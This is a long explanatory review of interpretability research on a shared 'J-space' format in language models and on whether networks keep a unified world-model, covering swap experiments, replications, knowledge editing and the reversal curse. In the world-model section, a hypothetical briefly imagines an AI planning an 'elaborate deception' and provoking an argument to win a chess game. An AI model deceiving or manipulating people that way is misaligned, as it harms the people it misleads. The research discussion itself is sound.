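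Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, explains how a tuned lens differs from a Jacobian in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of reviews that Anthropic invited. A tuned lens learns what usually accompanies an activation at the end of the network, including whatever later layers compute from it. A Jacobian measures the effect of changing the activation by an amount too small to trigger that further computation.

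*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compared the logit and Jacobian lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt was an unfinished sentence about the animal that spins webs, ending at "has". With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, while with the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26.

### The J-space is not a subspace

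The J-space is the set of activations that are weighted sums of at most k lens vectors, with nonnegative weights. Gurnee and colleagues usually set k to 25 or less.

The J-space is not a linear subspace, because adding two of its points can give a point outside it. For example, the red, green and blue arrows from the toy model of superposition can serve as three lens vectors in a plane. With k = 1, the J-space is three rays from the origin, one along each arrow. Red plus green is (1, 0) + (−1/2, √3/2) = (1/2, √3/2), which lies on none of the rays. The smallest linear subspace that contains all three rays is the whole plane.

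The same thing happens in a language model, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions. The lens vectors together typically span the entire stream, so the J-space is restricted only by the limit on how many of them can be active at once. It is a collection of cones, one for each choice of k vectors.

To find the J-space part of an activation, an algorithm searches for the k lens vectors whose weighted sum best reproduces that activation. The weighted sum is the J-space part, and the rest is the remainder. The algorithm repeats the search for each activation because removing a fixed set of directions to delete the J-space would delete the whole stream.

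### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors in the activations and left everything else unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

The exchange follows a simple formula. If the two lens vectors are the columns of a matrix V, then

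$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which measures how much of each vector h contains even if the vectors are not perpendicular, and σ exchanges the two amounts. With the lens vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the activation (4, 1, 7) becomes (1, 4, 7).

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test with 14 categories, such as countries and animals, and random targets outside the model's ten most likely answers. A swap counted as a success if the target then reached the top five. Some success is guaranteed because the Jacobian lens selects directions that lead to words. The more informative comparison is with a direction for the same concept found without the lens. To get one, they recorded the activation just before the model answered a request to talk about the concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts.

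They split each of these concept vectors into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance. After scaling all the changes to the same size, they made the swap with each part separately. They also ran a similar test on 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, and counted a swap as successful if the answer implied by the new intermediate ranked first. In that test, the J-space part accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of the variance.

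| What the swap exchanged | Naming an item: target in the top five | Two-step questions: implied answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

The last row tests whether an indirect route could explain the result in the row above it. Changing the remainder at one layer could lead later layers to work out the new concept and write it into the J-space, which would then produce the answer. Gurnee and colleagues blocked this route by clamping the relevant J-space coordinates, holding them at their values from an undisturbed run at every position and layer. Changing the remainder then had almost no effect, which suggests that its earlier successes had depended on the J-space.

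However, the clamp also keeps the original concept in the J-space, so the new concept in the remainder has to compete with it. The result shows that the answer follows the J-space when the two parts hold different concepts, but not how the remainder could affect the answer without that competition.

### One edit, several readers

Ruthenis's argument requires different parts of the network to read the same message for different purposes, which is more than a direction that controls the model's output. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to find "spider" before it can find 8. Replacing the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the implied answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

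Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate ("spider") took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer ("8"), which favours a real intermediate step. If these swaps worked because the vector for "spider" already contained some of the vector for "8", both should take effect at the same depth.

The most direct test of a common format applied one edit to several questions. Researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that the questions must share one representation of the country, because editing one of several separate copies would have changed only one answer. The construction of the lens strengthens this argument.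 The lens finds the direction that leads to the word "France", but the part of the network that retrieves a capital must output "Paris", and the method does not force that part to read the same direction.

The full test covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, and the swap gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none. As *J-Space* points out, these results are good evidence that questions reuse a concept, but the concept does not fully control the answers. Most failures came where the model's activation had contained little of the original lens vector before the swap. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the number swaps may have failed because the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or because its code for them does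 not match the lens vectors for the corresponding words.

Swaps of larger numbers did work in an arithmetic problem. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 as the layers progressed. On Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made the model answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The answer depended on which step's result was replaced, so later steps computed with the 63 rather than just repeating it. But swapping the original 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, which suggests that the first addition took place outside the J-space.

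### Tasks that do not need the J-space

To see which tasks depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in one language and several tasks that all depend on knowing which language it is. They then exchanged that language for another in the J-space. For a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
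| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, answers about the language followed the swap on almost every trial, but the continuations and the detection of foreign sentences hardly changed. "Spanish" appeared in the lens during every task, so the lens can show a concept that the model isn't using for the task.

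However, the swap covered only the tokens of the question, so the model could still have taken the language from the passage itself when continuing it. A related experiment avoided this problem by making the swap at every position. When a text has lines of fixed width, a language model has to track how many characters it has written to know where to break the line. While Sonnet 4.5 was continuing such a text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap that turned any count in the forties into one in the sixties did not move the line break.

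When the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers appeared in the J-space, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the length, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The model evidently keeps the count in some other format, which it uses for line breaks, and puts it into the J-space when a question requires it. Someone who read only the J-space would miss the count during ordinary writing.

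Another experiment distinguished two codes for the same property. Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-space part from a probe for real Python code, and told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python. The instruction raised "python" in the lens's ranking but hardly changed the probe's reading. Genuine past-tense sentences moved the reading of a similar probe for tense by about six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

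They also removed the J-space more broadly by deleting the ten most active lens directions at each position, while keeping those for the words the model was about to say. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero under the heaviest version. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice knowledge questions and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected. Summaries, translations, analogies and free-form trivia answers became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. The deletion hurt performance on maths problems less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered at once, presumably because written steps don't have to stay in the activations.

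Gurnee and colleagues call the unaffected tasks automatic and the others flexible, but they can't predict which kind a new task will be. For example, multiple-choice questions were unaffected while free-form trivia was affected, although both test factual knowledge.

### Neurons and heads that use the format

The J-space has a recognisable structure only in some layers. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, its readings concentrate on a few tokens, and the same concept tends to persist across neighbouring positions. In the last layers, the readings become predictions of the next token. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the early layers lack such content or the lens fails to read it.

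They found evidence for a boundary around layer 38 without using the lens. In sentences such as one about a sister who has always wanted to visit a country, they replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

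If many neurons read the J-space, its directions should affect them strongly. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions to each layer's neurons and measured the size of the output. In the middle layers, lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did, while directions that individual neurons write produced outputs about the same size as random ones. The researchers also compared each neuron's weights with equal numbers of lens vectors and directions from neurons in neighbouring layers. The share of neurons whose best match was a lens vector rose from about 15% in the early layers to 60–65% in the middle layers. Neurons that read the J-space were most common early in the band, and neurons that write to it were most common late.

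Attention heads carry the same content between positions. To find the heads that do this most, the researchers scored each head on how strongly it passed on lens vectors and how well it kept them distinct, and selected the top 1% in the middle layers. When they switched these heads off, 67% of the lens's top 25 tokens remained in the top 25 at the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

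The effect was much larger when a task depended on moving a concept. In one test, the researchers told the model that they might have inserted a thought and asked what it detected. While the model read the question, they added the lens vector for a concept such as "lightning". The model reported the concept at a rate of 0.54 normally and 0.09 with the selected heads off. Switching off random heads did not lower the rate. Like Wang's ablation of copying heads, this test links the weights to an ability but does not show a double dissociation.

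These connections may be strong partly because the lens selects directions with a large effect on the output, and such directions will often have a large effect on the components in between. The ten-to-one ratio also comes from feeding neurons a single direction, and it may differ when the rest of an ordinary activation is present. The swaps are therefore better evidence of a shared format than the connections alone, because the same edit affects the answers to different questions.

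### How much fits

To estimate how many lens vectors are active at once, Gurnee and colleagues added vectors to their reconstruction of an activation until the next one improved it less than a vector from a random set would. The median count was about 25 in the middle layers. With that many vectors, the J-space part accounted for at most 10% of an activation's variance beyond what random directions could explain.

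The number of separate ideas is smaller, because several lens vectors often describe one thing. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the lens's top 25 at any one position, counting a word if it appeared at any middle layer, and only one or two at a single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, the lens soon showed nearly the whole 80-word list, including words the model had not yet read, apparently because the model represented the category through many of its members. When the list changed to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

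Some tasks also competed for the J-space more than others. The model could keep two concepts there while copying an unrelated sentence, and they appeared together about as often as expected by chance. But a concept and the answer to a mental calculation rarely appeared at the same position. The answer reached the top five in 95% of trials when the calculation was the only task, and in 72% when the model also had to keep a concept in mind.

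### What the lens misses

Since each lens vector belongs to one token, the lens has no single vector for "photosynthesis" or "Tchaikovsky", which are several tokens long. On a question that involved photosynthesis, it could show only "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built an alternative that finds one direction per word from texts for which the word is a natural continuation. By replacing the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, they changed the answer to a question about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But the method requires a list of words in advance, and like the tuned lens it sometimes shows the final answer too early.

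A list of tokens also leaves out how the concepts are related. If the tokens are "spider", "legs" and "eight", the model may be representing that spiders have eight legs, or it may be representing three unrelated ideas. Some readings make no sense to people, and Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often this happens.

The 90% or more of the variance outside the J-space includes a lot that the model uses, though it doesn't translate into 90% of the information. Gurnee and colleagues decomposed activations into sparse autoencoder features and found that at most about 15% of the features lined up with the J-space, after excluding those that just promote the next word. Many of the others represented syntax and similar details, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

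### Why the format would follow the vocabulary

The algebra for a message with many readers shows why a shared code is hard to change, but not which code the network settles on. Nanda offers an explanation for both the sharing and the link to words. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up facts about him, such as basketball and Chicago, before it is clear which of them the text will need. Many names lead to "basketball" and many later computations could use it, so with one direction for the concept, each pair of components doesn't need its own code. Nanda expects a concept that passes between only two particular circuits to have a private code instead, consistent with the algebra for a single reader.

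Choosing a direction is then a coordination problem, because every component that writes or reads the concept has to use the same one. Nanda suggests that on any one text, training may reinforce a fairly arbitrary direction. But many texts eventually require the model to produce the word for the concept, which pulls the direction slightly towards the one that produces that word. Over many updates, the arbitrary parts would cancel and the common part would add up. This is a hypothesis, and neither he nor Gurnee and colleagues tested it by tracking the directions during training.

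### Commentaries and replications

In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache see several parallels with the brain's workspace and note that nobody designed the J-space or trained the model to have one. They also list differences. In their theory, the workspace has its own neurons with long connections, while the J-space is a set of directions in ordinary units that also carry other content. The brain sustains the workspace through loops, and a transformer has none within one pass through its layers, although later layers can continue processing that earlier ones began.

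In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that Gurnee and colleagues had not shown the abrupt, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace that the theory predicts. The Anthropic team then added the analysis of mixed countries. Dehaene and Naccache also suggested testing whether the J-space helps a model connect items separated in time. The team gave the model sequences in which the first word determined the last, with varying numbers of distracting words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired predictions across longer gaps but not when there was no gap.

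Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, most of them at Eleos AI Research, distinguish three claims in their commentary. The weakest is that some representations are unusually available for report and reasoning, and Butlin and his colleagues consider the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form one stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and how it spreads. The strongest adds the specialised modules of global workspace theory. They consider the evidence for a single stream suggestive, but each head that relays J-space content might carry only part of it, and nobody yet knows how content gets in. Lens vectors could also all have large effects for different reasons, since the method selects for large effects.

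The J-space is evidence for a common format in Ruthenis's sense. But a network can have a common format without modules, so the J-space is hardly any evidence for the planner, world-model and heuristics that he expects to use that format.

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to replicate the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 texts instead of 1,000. Their results were mixed:

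| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports by swapping concepts | A weak but positive effect |
| Similarity of lens vectors across layers | Similar blocks of layers, with less distinct boundaries |
| Keeping a concept in mind while copying a sentence | Moderate success |
| Finding and swapping intermediates across languages | Replicated |
| Swapping intermediates in two-step factual questions | Worked, but swapping the answer always worked better |
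| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

The result for two-step questions matters most, because on Claude the earlier effect of intermediate swaps was the evidence for a separate step. Nanda thinks his questions were too easy and used pairs, such as France and Paris, whose directions may be closely related. He says the failures on rhymes and arithmetic may come from experimental mistakes or a weaker model. He still considers the core claims replicated. The replication supports a shared set of readable directions in a second family of models, but the evidence that reasoning passes through them comes mainly from Claude.

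Qwen's vocabulary contains single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean". Nanda's team also found that these tokens appeared in the lens on ambiguous text, for example after a line that looked like prose until a line break suggested a poem. The Anthropic experiments had not shown this. In an example the team selected, the model explained the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but it praised the nutritional value of eggs after the team pushed its activations away from the directions for these tokens.

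The same intervention made the model less likely to recognise what kind of text it was reading, across several kinds of wordplay and verse. But simply deleting the directions had little effect, and the team had chosen prompts on which the tokens appeared. If the finding holds up, the shared format includes some information about what the model is doing with a text, as well as what the text is about.

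## Whether a network keeps its knowledge of the world in one store

The J-space holds a few dozen lens vectors at a time, so it can show only what a model is working with at that moment. Most of what the model knows stays in its weights until a text makes it relevant. Ruthenis expects a capable system to gather this knowledge into one world-model with one format. To test this, researchers need a definition of a world-model that they can check by experiment.

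### What counts as a world-model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define one by comparing two routes. On one route, an observation α turns the state of the world w into an input, the network's early layers f₁ turn the input into activations, and a simple function g reads a description off those activations. On the other, a simple function φ produces the description directly from the world. The activations contain a world-model if both routes give the same result:

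$$\varphi(w) = g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big)$$

One example is a transformer trained to predict moves in Othello, a game in which placing a disc can flip lines of the opponent's discs. Here w is a game in progress, and α converts it to a list of moves. The network receives only this list, not the board. The description records whether each of the 64 squares is empty, black or white, and g is a linear probe. The definition holds, at least approximately, if the probe recovers the actual board.

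Further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world-model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can read it from the input. A linear function of the move list can compute which Othello squares are occupied, because a square fills when someone plays there, so a successful probe for occupancy would be weak evidence of a learned world-model. The colours of the discs are a better test, because later moves can flip them. A world-model is emergent if no simple function can read it from the output either. It is causal if the output depends on it, so that changing the activations until the probe decodes a different board also changes the predicted moves to match that board.

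Under these conditions, linear maps of world geography inside language models may not count as learned, since statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough map. Good performance is also not enough by itself. A program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table has no world-model in this sense.

Zhang's *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* found evidence for the causal condition in two networks that simulate the video games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read the positions of objects, and shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed the networks' predictions accordingly. The Othello network is only a partial match, because it also relies on brittle rules of thumb.

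The definition does not require a single store. Li and colleagues call a world-model local if it works only for some states of the world, and speculate that researchers can hope to find only local ones in general-purpose systems. A language model could have separate descriptions of board games and street plans, each in its own format.

### The case for a single store

Ruthenis gives several reasons to expect more unity than that. The further ahead a system plans, the more its best action depends on distant things, so it has to relate facts from different parts of its knowledge. A large change in one area often matters elsewhere, so the system has to update its knowledge of other areas too. A planner also can't know in advance which facts a goal will involve, so it needs access to all of them. In his example, the success of an elaborate deception could depend on the weather on Mars.

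He illustrates the argument with an AI that plays chess and argues with people. If the two tasks never affect each other, it can learn a separate model for each. But if its opponent talks during the match, the tasks do affect each other. A heated argument may distract the opponent and so change which moves to expect. The opponent's style of play may reveal how they think, and losing may change their mood and therefore which arguments will work. The AI could even start an argument to win the game.

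The example shows that information has to travel between the two domains, but two stores with a channel between them would also allow that. All the information that travels in the example is about the present situation. A network could pool such information in its activations, in something like the J-space, while keeping its knowledge of chess openings and of rhetoric in separate weights. Ruthenis also appeals to Dehaene's account of consciousness, but that account concerns what the brain brings together at one moment, not whether it keeps its knowledge in one store. His argument supports a shared format better than a single location, since a planner that draws on many stores would benefit if they all used the same format.

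### What the Gooder Regulator theorem proves

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* uses the Gooder Regulator theorem to argue that capable systems need a world-model. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth published the theorem in 2021. In it, a system receives training data X about some part of the world S and keeps a summary M of the data. Later it receives further information Y and chooses an action using only M and Y. If Y varies enough, the smallest M that still allows the best action for every Y must correspond one-to-one to P(S | X), the probability of each possible state of S given the data.

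Suppose S is whether it will rain, getting wet is a loss of 1, and carrying an umbrella is a loss of c. It is best to carry the umbrella when the probability of rain, p, is greater than c. If c is always 0.5, M needs only one bit, for whether p is above 0.5. If c can take any value, M has to distinguish a p of 0.6 from a p of 0.7, because the best actions differ when c is 0.65. The same reasoning applies to any other two values of p, so M must encode p itself.

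The result depends on three assumptions: the system acts optimally, its summary is as small as possible, and its circumstances vary enough for every difference in probability to matter. Trained networks satisfy none of them exactly. Wentworth set out to repair an older theorem by Conant and Ashby (1970), whose usefulness Li and colleagues doubt because its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings. A weaker conclusion still holds, which is that a system that acts well in many different circumstances must have kept the information its actions depend on.

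The theorem doesn't show where that information is or how the system encodes it. If the system also tracks the probability q that the bus will be late, one part could hold p and another q, or one part could hold p + q and another p − q. Both arrangements correspond one-to-one to the pair (p, q), and both satisfy the theorem. Without the requirement that M be as small as possible, the system could also keep several copies of p in different codes.

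### Would the store contain familiar concepts?

Even a single store would be hard to read if its contents matched no human concepts. Ruthenis expects them to match because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the useful ways to summarise the world depend mostly on the world, not on the mind studying it. An abstraction here is a summary of a system that keeps only the information relevant to things far away from it. Individual trees in a savannah differ in many details, but their genes and the available water limit what shapes they can take and where they can grow. A person and a network that each study enough of these trees should arrive at roughly the same summary.

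Ruthenis notes that someone who learns about people country by country will form concepts of nationalities, while someone who learns about them by occupation will form concepts such as "mathematician". Nobody can reconstruct the second set from the first, though both are useful and describe real regularities. He doesn't consider this difficulty serious, because the world still determines each set.

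A commenter on the essay thought the problem was more serious. A network may contain several versions of a concept that all roughly match the human one, and it may hardly represent other ways of dividing up the world. The versions it contains can depend on its training, and the versions an interpreter finds can depend on the interpreter's method of reading the weights. Another commenter pointed out that even a strong version of the hypothesis covers only concepts that have a natural abstraction, that the network has learned well enough, and that people can understand. The concept of a tree probably meets all three conditions, but it is less clear that "human values" does.

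### Editing one fact

If a network kept everything about Rome in one entry, changing that entry should change all its output about Rome. Ruthenis cites evidence against this from ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a language model that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote about the tower as if it stood there, but did not mention the tower when writing about Rome. An edit about cheese also did not carry over to particular kinds of cheese.

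A simplified version of the method shows why. ROME treats a weight matrix W in one layer's neurons as a memory that turns a key, the activation for a subject, into a value, the information about it. If k is the key for the Eiffel Tower, with length 1, and v is the desired change in its value, the edit is

$$W' = W + v k^{\top}$$

For the tower's key, the output changes by v. For a key k′ perpendicular to k, the added term is zero, so the output stays the same. If the prompt "Rome" produces such a key, the edit can't affect the output for that prompt.

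The failure shows that related facts have separate entries and that changing one doesn't update the others. Those entries could still belong to one store, just as a library with one card per fact still has a single filing system. The edit is also artificial, since training changes many weights at once. Ruthenis thinks the evidence is probably due both to people not seeing the world-model properly in current systems and to those systems not yet being capable enough to need a unified one.

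More recent work has not solved the problem. The review *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) still lists the failure of edits to update logically related facts as a drawback of storing knowledge in weights. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested 100 edits on models that fill in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Where a logical consequence could be checked, one model was right a third of the time, across only nine edits, and another was right half the time, across only eight.

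### Facts that work in only one direction

Training can leave the same gap as editing. A model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" often can't name the director when asked about the film, a failure researchers have called the reversal curse since 2023. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, asked what changes inside a model when training fixes this. They trained models on some facts in both directions, to teach them the relation is reversible, and on others only forwards. They then tested the forward-only facts in reverse.

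A model trained in the ordinary way, to predict the next word, gave almost no correct answers. Two methods that hide words and train the model to restore them did better. One uses a model that can use context from both directions, and the other puts a copy with hidden words in front of the complete sentence.

| Data | Model that looks both ways | Masked copy placed first | Either method, if it never hides the first name |
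|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of invented words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that the improvement depends on practice at predicting the first name. Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared neuron activations for a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a linear probe could not distinguish the change in activations between a fact and its reverse from some other changes between facts. In the model that used masked copies, the change looked like one between unrelated facts. The models seem to have learned a second entry for each reversed fact rather than one entry that serves both questions. The entries could still be linked nonlinearly, and the largest model had only 4 billion parameters.

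Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, got a different result by adding sentences with no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the training data. A model with a billion parameters then answered up to 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none without the added sentences.

A simplified case with one couple shows how empty sentences can help. Let a matrix have a column for each person in the question (Alice, then Bob) and a row for each possible answer in the same order. "Alice's husband is Bob" requires a 1 in the lower left, and the reversed fact would be an entry c in the upper right. In the simple transformer that Ma and colleagues analysed, gradient descent favours matrices with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is low for matrices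 made of few independent patterns. If the data require nothing else, the smallest solution has c = 0. The identity sentences add a 1 for each person's own name:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&c\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The nuclear norm is now √5 ≈ 2.24 if c = 0 and 2 if c = 1, so the solution with the smallest norm includes the reversed fact. The matrix then has a single pattern in which Alice and Bob are interchangeable. Whether a network links a fact to its reverse can therefore depend on details of the training data unrelated to the fact.

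### Stored but out of reach

A model can also have a fact but fail to retrieve it because of how the prompt is worded. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained one copy of a small model on invented capitals written only as statements, and another on the same capitals written in five forms, such as questions and commands. They then trained both copies identically on new capitals, all written as statements. Both could complete "The capital of X is" for nearly every new country. When prompted with "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training, the copy trained only on statements gave the right capital 0% of the time, and the other copy did so 97.7% of the time.

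The first copy did contain the facts. Replacing its activation just before the answer with the one that the statement form produced raised its accuracy on the list form from 0% to 96.3%. A single direction accounted for most of this gain, and a direction computed from capitals worked almost as well on birth years as one computed from birth years (96.9% against 97.1%). So separate facts can share a means of access even when they have separate entries, which is closer to what Ruthenis expects. These results also show that testing a model with only one kind of question can badly underestimate what its weights contain.

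### Orbits without forces

A network whose abilities all draw on one world model should easily learn any new task about the same world. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They train a network on one task, fine-tune it on many small data sets whose answers depend only on the state of the world, and check how it generalizes to new inputs. A network that has learned the state should give similar answers for inputs that lead to similar states.

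Their main example is a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. But when they fine-tuned it on tasks that depend on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, it often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

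They also trained it to predict the gravitational force and used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, one of them proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A network given the true state recovered Newton's law from every sample. The transformer need not contain any of the five formulas, because symbolic regression will also fit a formula to irregular errors, but the differences between them show that it had no single law to apply.

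The Othello results are similar. A transformer trained on 20 million games was no more likely than an untrained one to treat two move lists that lead to the same board alike (it scored 0.70, against 0.71). When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the board, it often got squares wrong, yet the legal moves on its mistaken board were the same as on the real one. It had kept about as much of the board as it needed to predict moves. These results are consistent with the probes that find an Othello board in activations, because a network can contain a description of the board without using it as the basis for new tasks.

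Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to the way Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens. The transformer had to learn which tokens were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, with some noise added, and varied how many past positions the network could see. With two positions, a linear probe read the force from the network's activations with an R² of about 0.999, and the shape of the orbit with an R² of about 0.9. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the shape.

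The network with the short view had moved towards Newton's description, which calculates the next step from forces, and the one with the long view towards Kepler's, which fits an ellipse and continues it. The longer view also gave more accurate long-range predictions. This is a small example of the objection to natural abstractions, because the same orbits support two descriptions and a design choice determined which one the network learned. The evidence comes from probes, so it does not show that either network used the quantities it represented.

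### A planner that reads a stored state

Ruthenis's third argument assumes a planner that consults the world-model. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found something like one in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no model of the game and no procedure for searching ahead. The researchers used probes to read its plans from its activations, and altering those plans changed what it did. Its planning resembled a search that runs from both ends at once. The agent began to benefit from extra computation at about the same time in training as the plans appeared.

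Such a search must repeatedly check the positions of walls and boxes, so the agent must keep that information where the search can reach it. This suggests that the planner reads a stored state through an interface. It is weak evidence on whether the store is unified, because the agent knows only one game.

### Facts from the prompt and facts from the weights

A language model also learns facts from its prompt. Ruthenis expects the model to encode these facts the same way it encodes facts from training. Researchers tested parts of this prediction in September and October 2026.

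The two kinds of fact seem to have different addresses. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and compared the activation at the end of a question about Alice with the one for a question about Bob. The difference was nearly the same whatever the names, and it reversed when the order of the facts did. Zhou describes the activation h for a question q about a list C as

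$$h(C,q) \approx c_C + a_p$$

where c_C depends on the list and a_p only on the position p of the relevant fact. Adding the vector a₂ − a₁ to a question about the first person in a new list of four should therefore produce the second person's food. Across all changes from one position to another, this worked in 84% of cases for a Qwen model, 54% for Gemma and 36% for Llama, while random vectors almost never worked. A fact in the weights has no position in the prompt, so the model must find it in some other way.

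Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, tested whether a small Qwen model looks up facts in its weights differently from records in its prompt. They took the difference between its activations for a question about Kenya's continent and one about China's. They then removed the part that represented the continents, and a direction that the model uses to choose between two records in its prompt. Reversing what remained changed both the answer and the continent that later layers represented. This shows that looking up a fact in the weights doesn't depend only on the direction for choosing records. It doesn't show that the model keeps the remainder separate from that direction, because removing the direction made the remainder perpendicular to it. In related tests, Llama showed no sustained effect of this kind.

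Once a model has found a fact, it may represent the content in much the same way whatever the source, along with a mark of where the fact came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had models answer "Paris" either from a document that said so or from memory, and then asked which source they had used. Changing or deleting the document after the answer never changed which source the model named. The named source did change every time the researchers took what the model had stored while processing the question and answer in one run and copied it into the other, in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

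In the two smaller models, shifting this stored information far enough along a few fitted directions reversed at least 98.9% of the replies. In the conditions that Afendulev and colleagues checked, the models could still repeat their answers and quote the document. This would be expected if the mark is separate from the content, but the study did not directly compare the codes for the content.

Another study found a signal whose format does change between tasks. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave models false claims, such as that grass is purple, either as definite or as an unverified rumour. Models followed the definite claims much more often. Swapping activations between the two versions along a single direction at each of several layers reproduced 30% to 68% of this difference, depending on the model.

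The direction that worked for colours closed only 9% of the gap on questions about objects' materials, compared with 57% for the direction fitted to those questions. But when Shih and colleagues kept the materials direction and inserted the amounts they had measured on colour questions, they closed 68%. The amount of authority carried over between tasks, but the direction encoding it mostly did not, so someone who had learned to read this signal on colour questions would have to find its direction again for materials.

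## Reading a whole world-model through its format

Ruthenis's biggest hope in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* is that people could learn a world-model's common format and then translate everything in it, instead of interpreting its concepts one by one.

### What a common format would save

Suppose a world-model has a million entries and a person needs ten minutes to interpret each one. Interpreting them all would take about 19 years of nonstop work. If all the entries share a format, a decoder can translate them automatically, and people only have to learn the format and check a sample. Checking 300 entries would take 50 hours.

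However, testing a sample gives only a limited guarantee. A decoder that is wrong on a share p of all entries gets all 300 random entries right with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. Passing this test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%, which still allows nearly 10,000 wrong entries.

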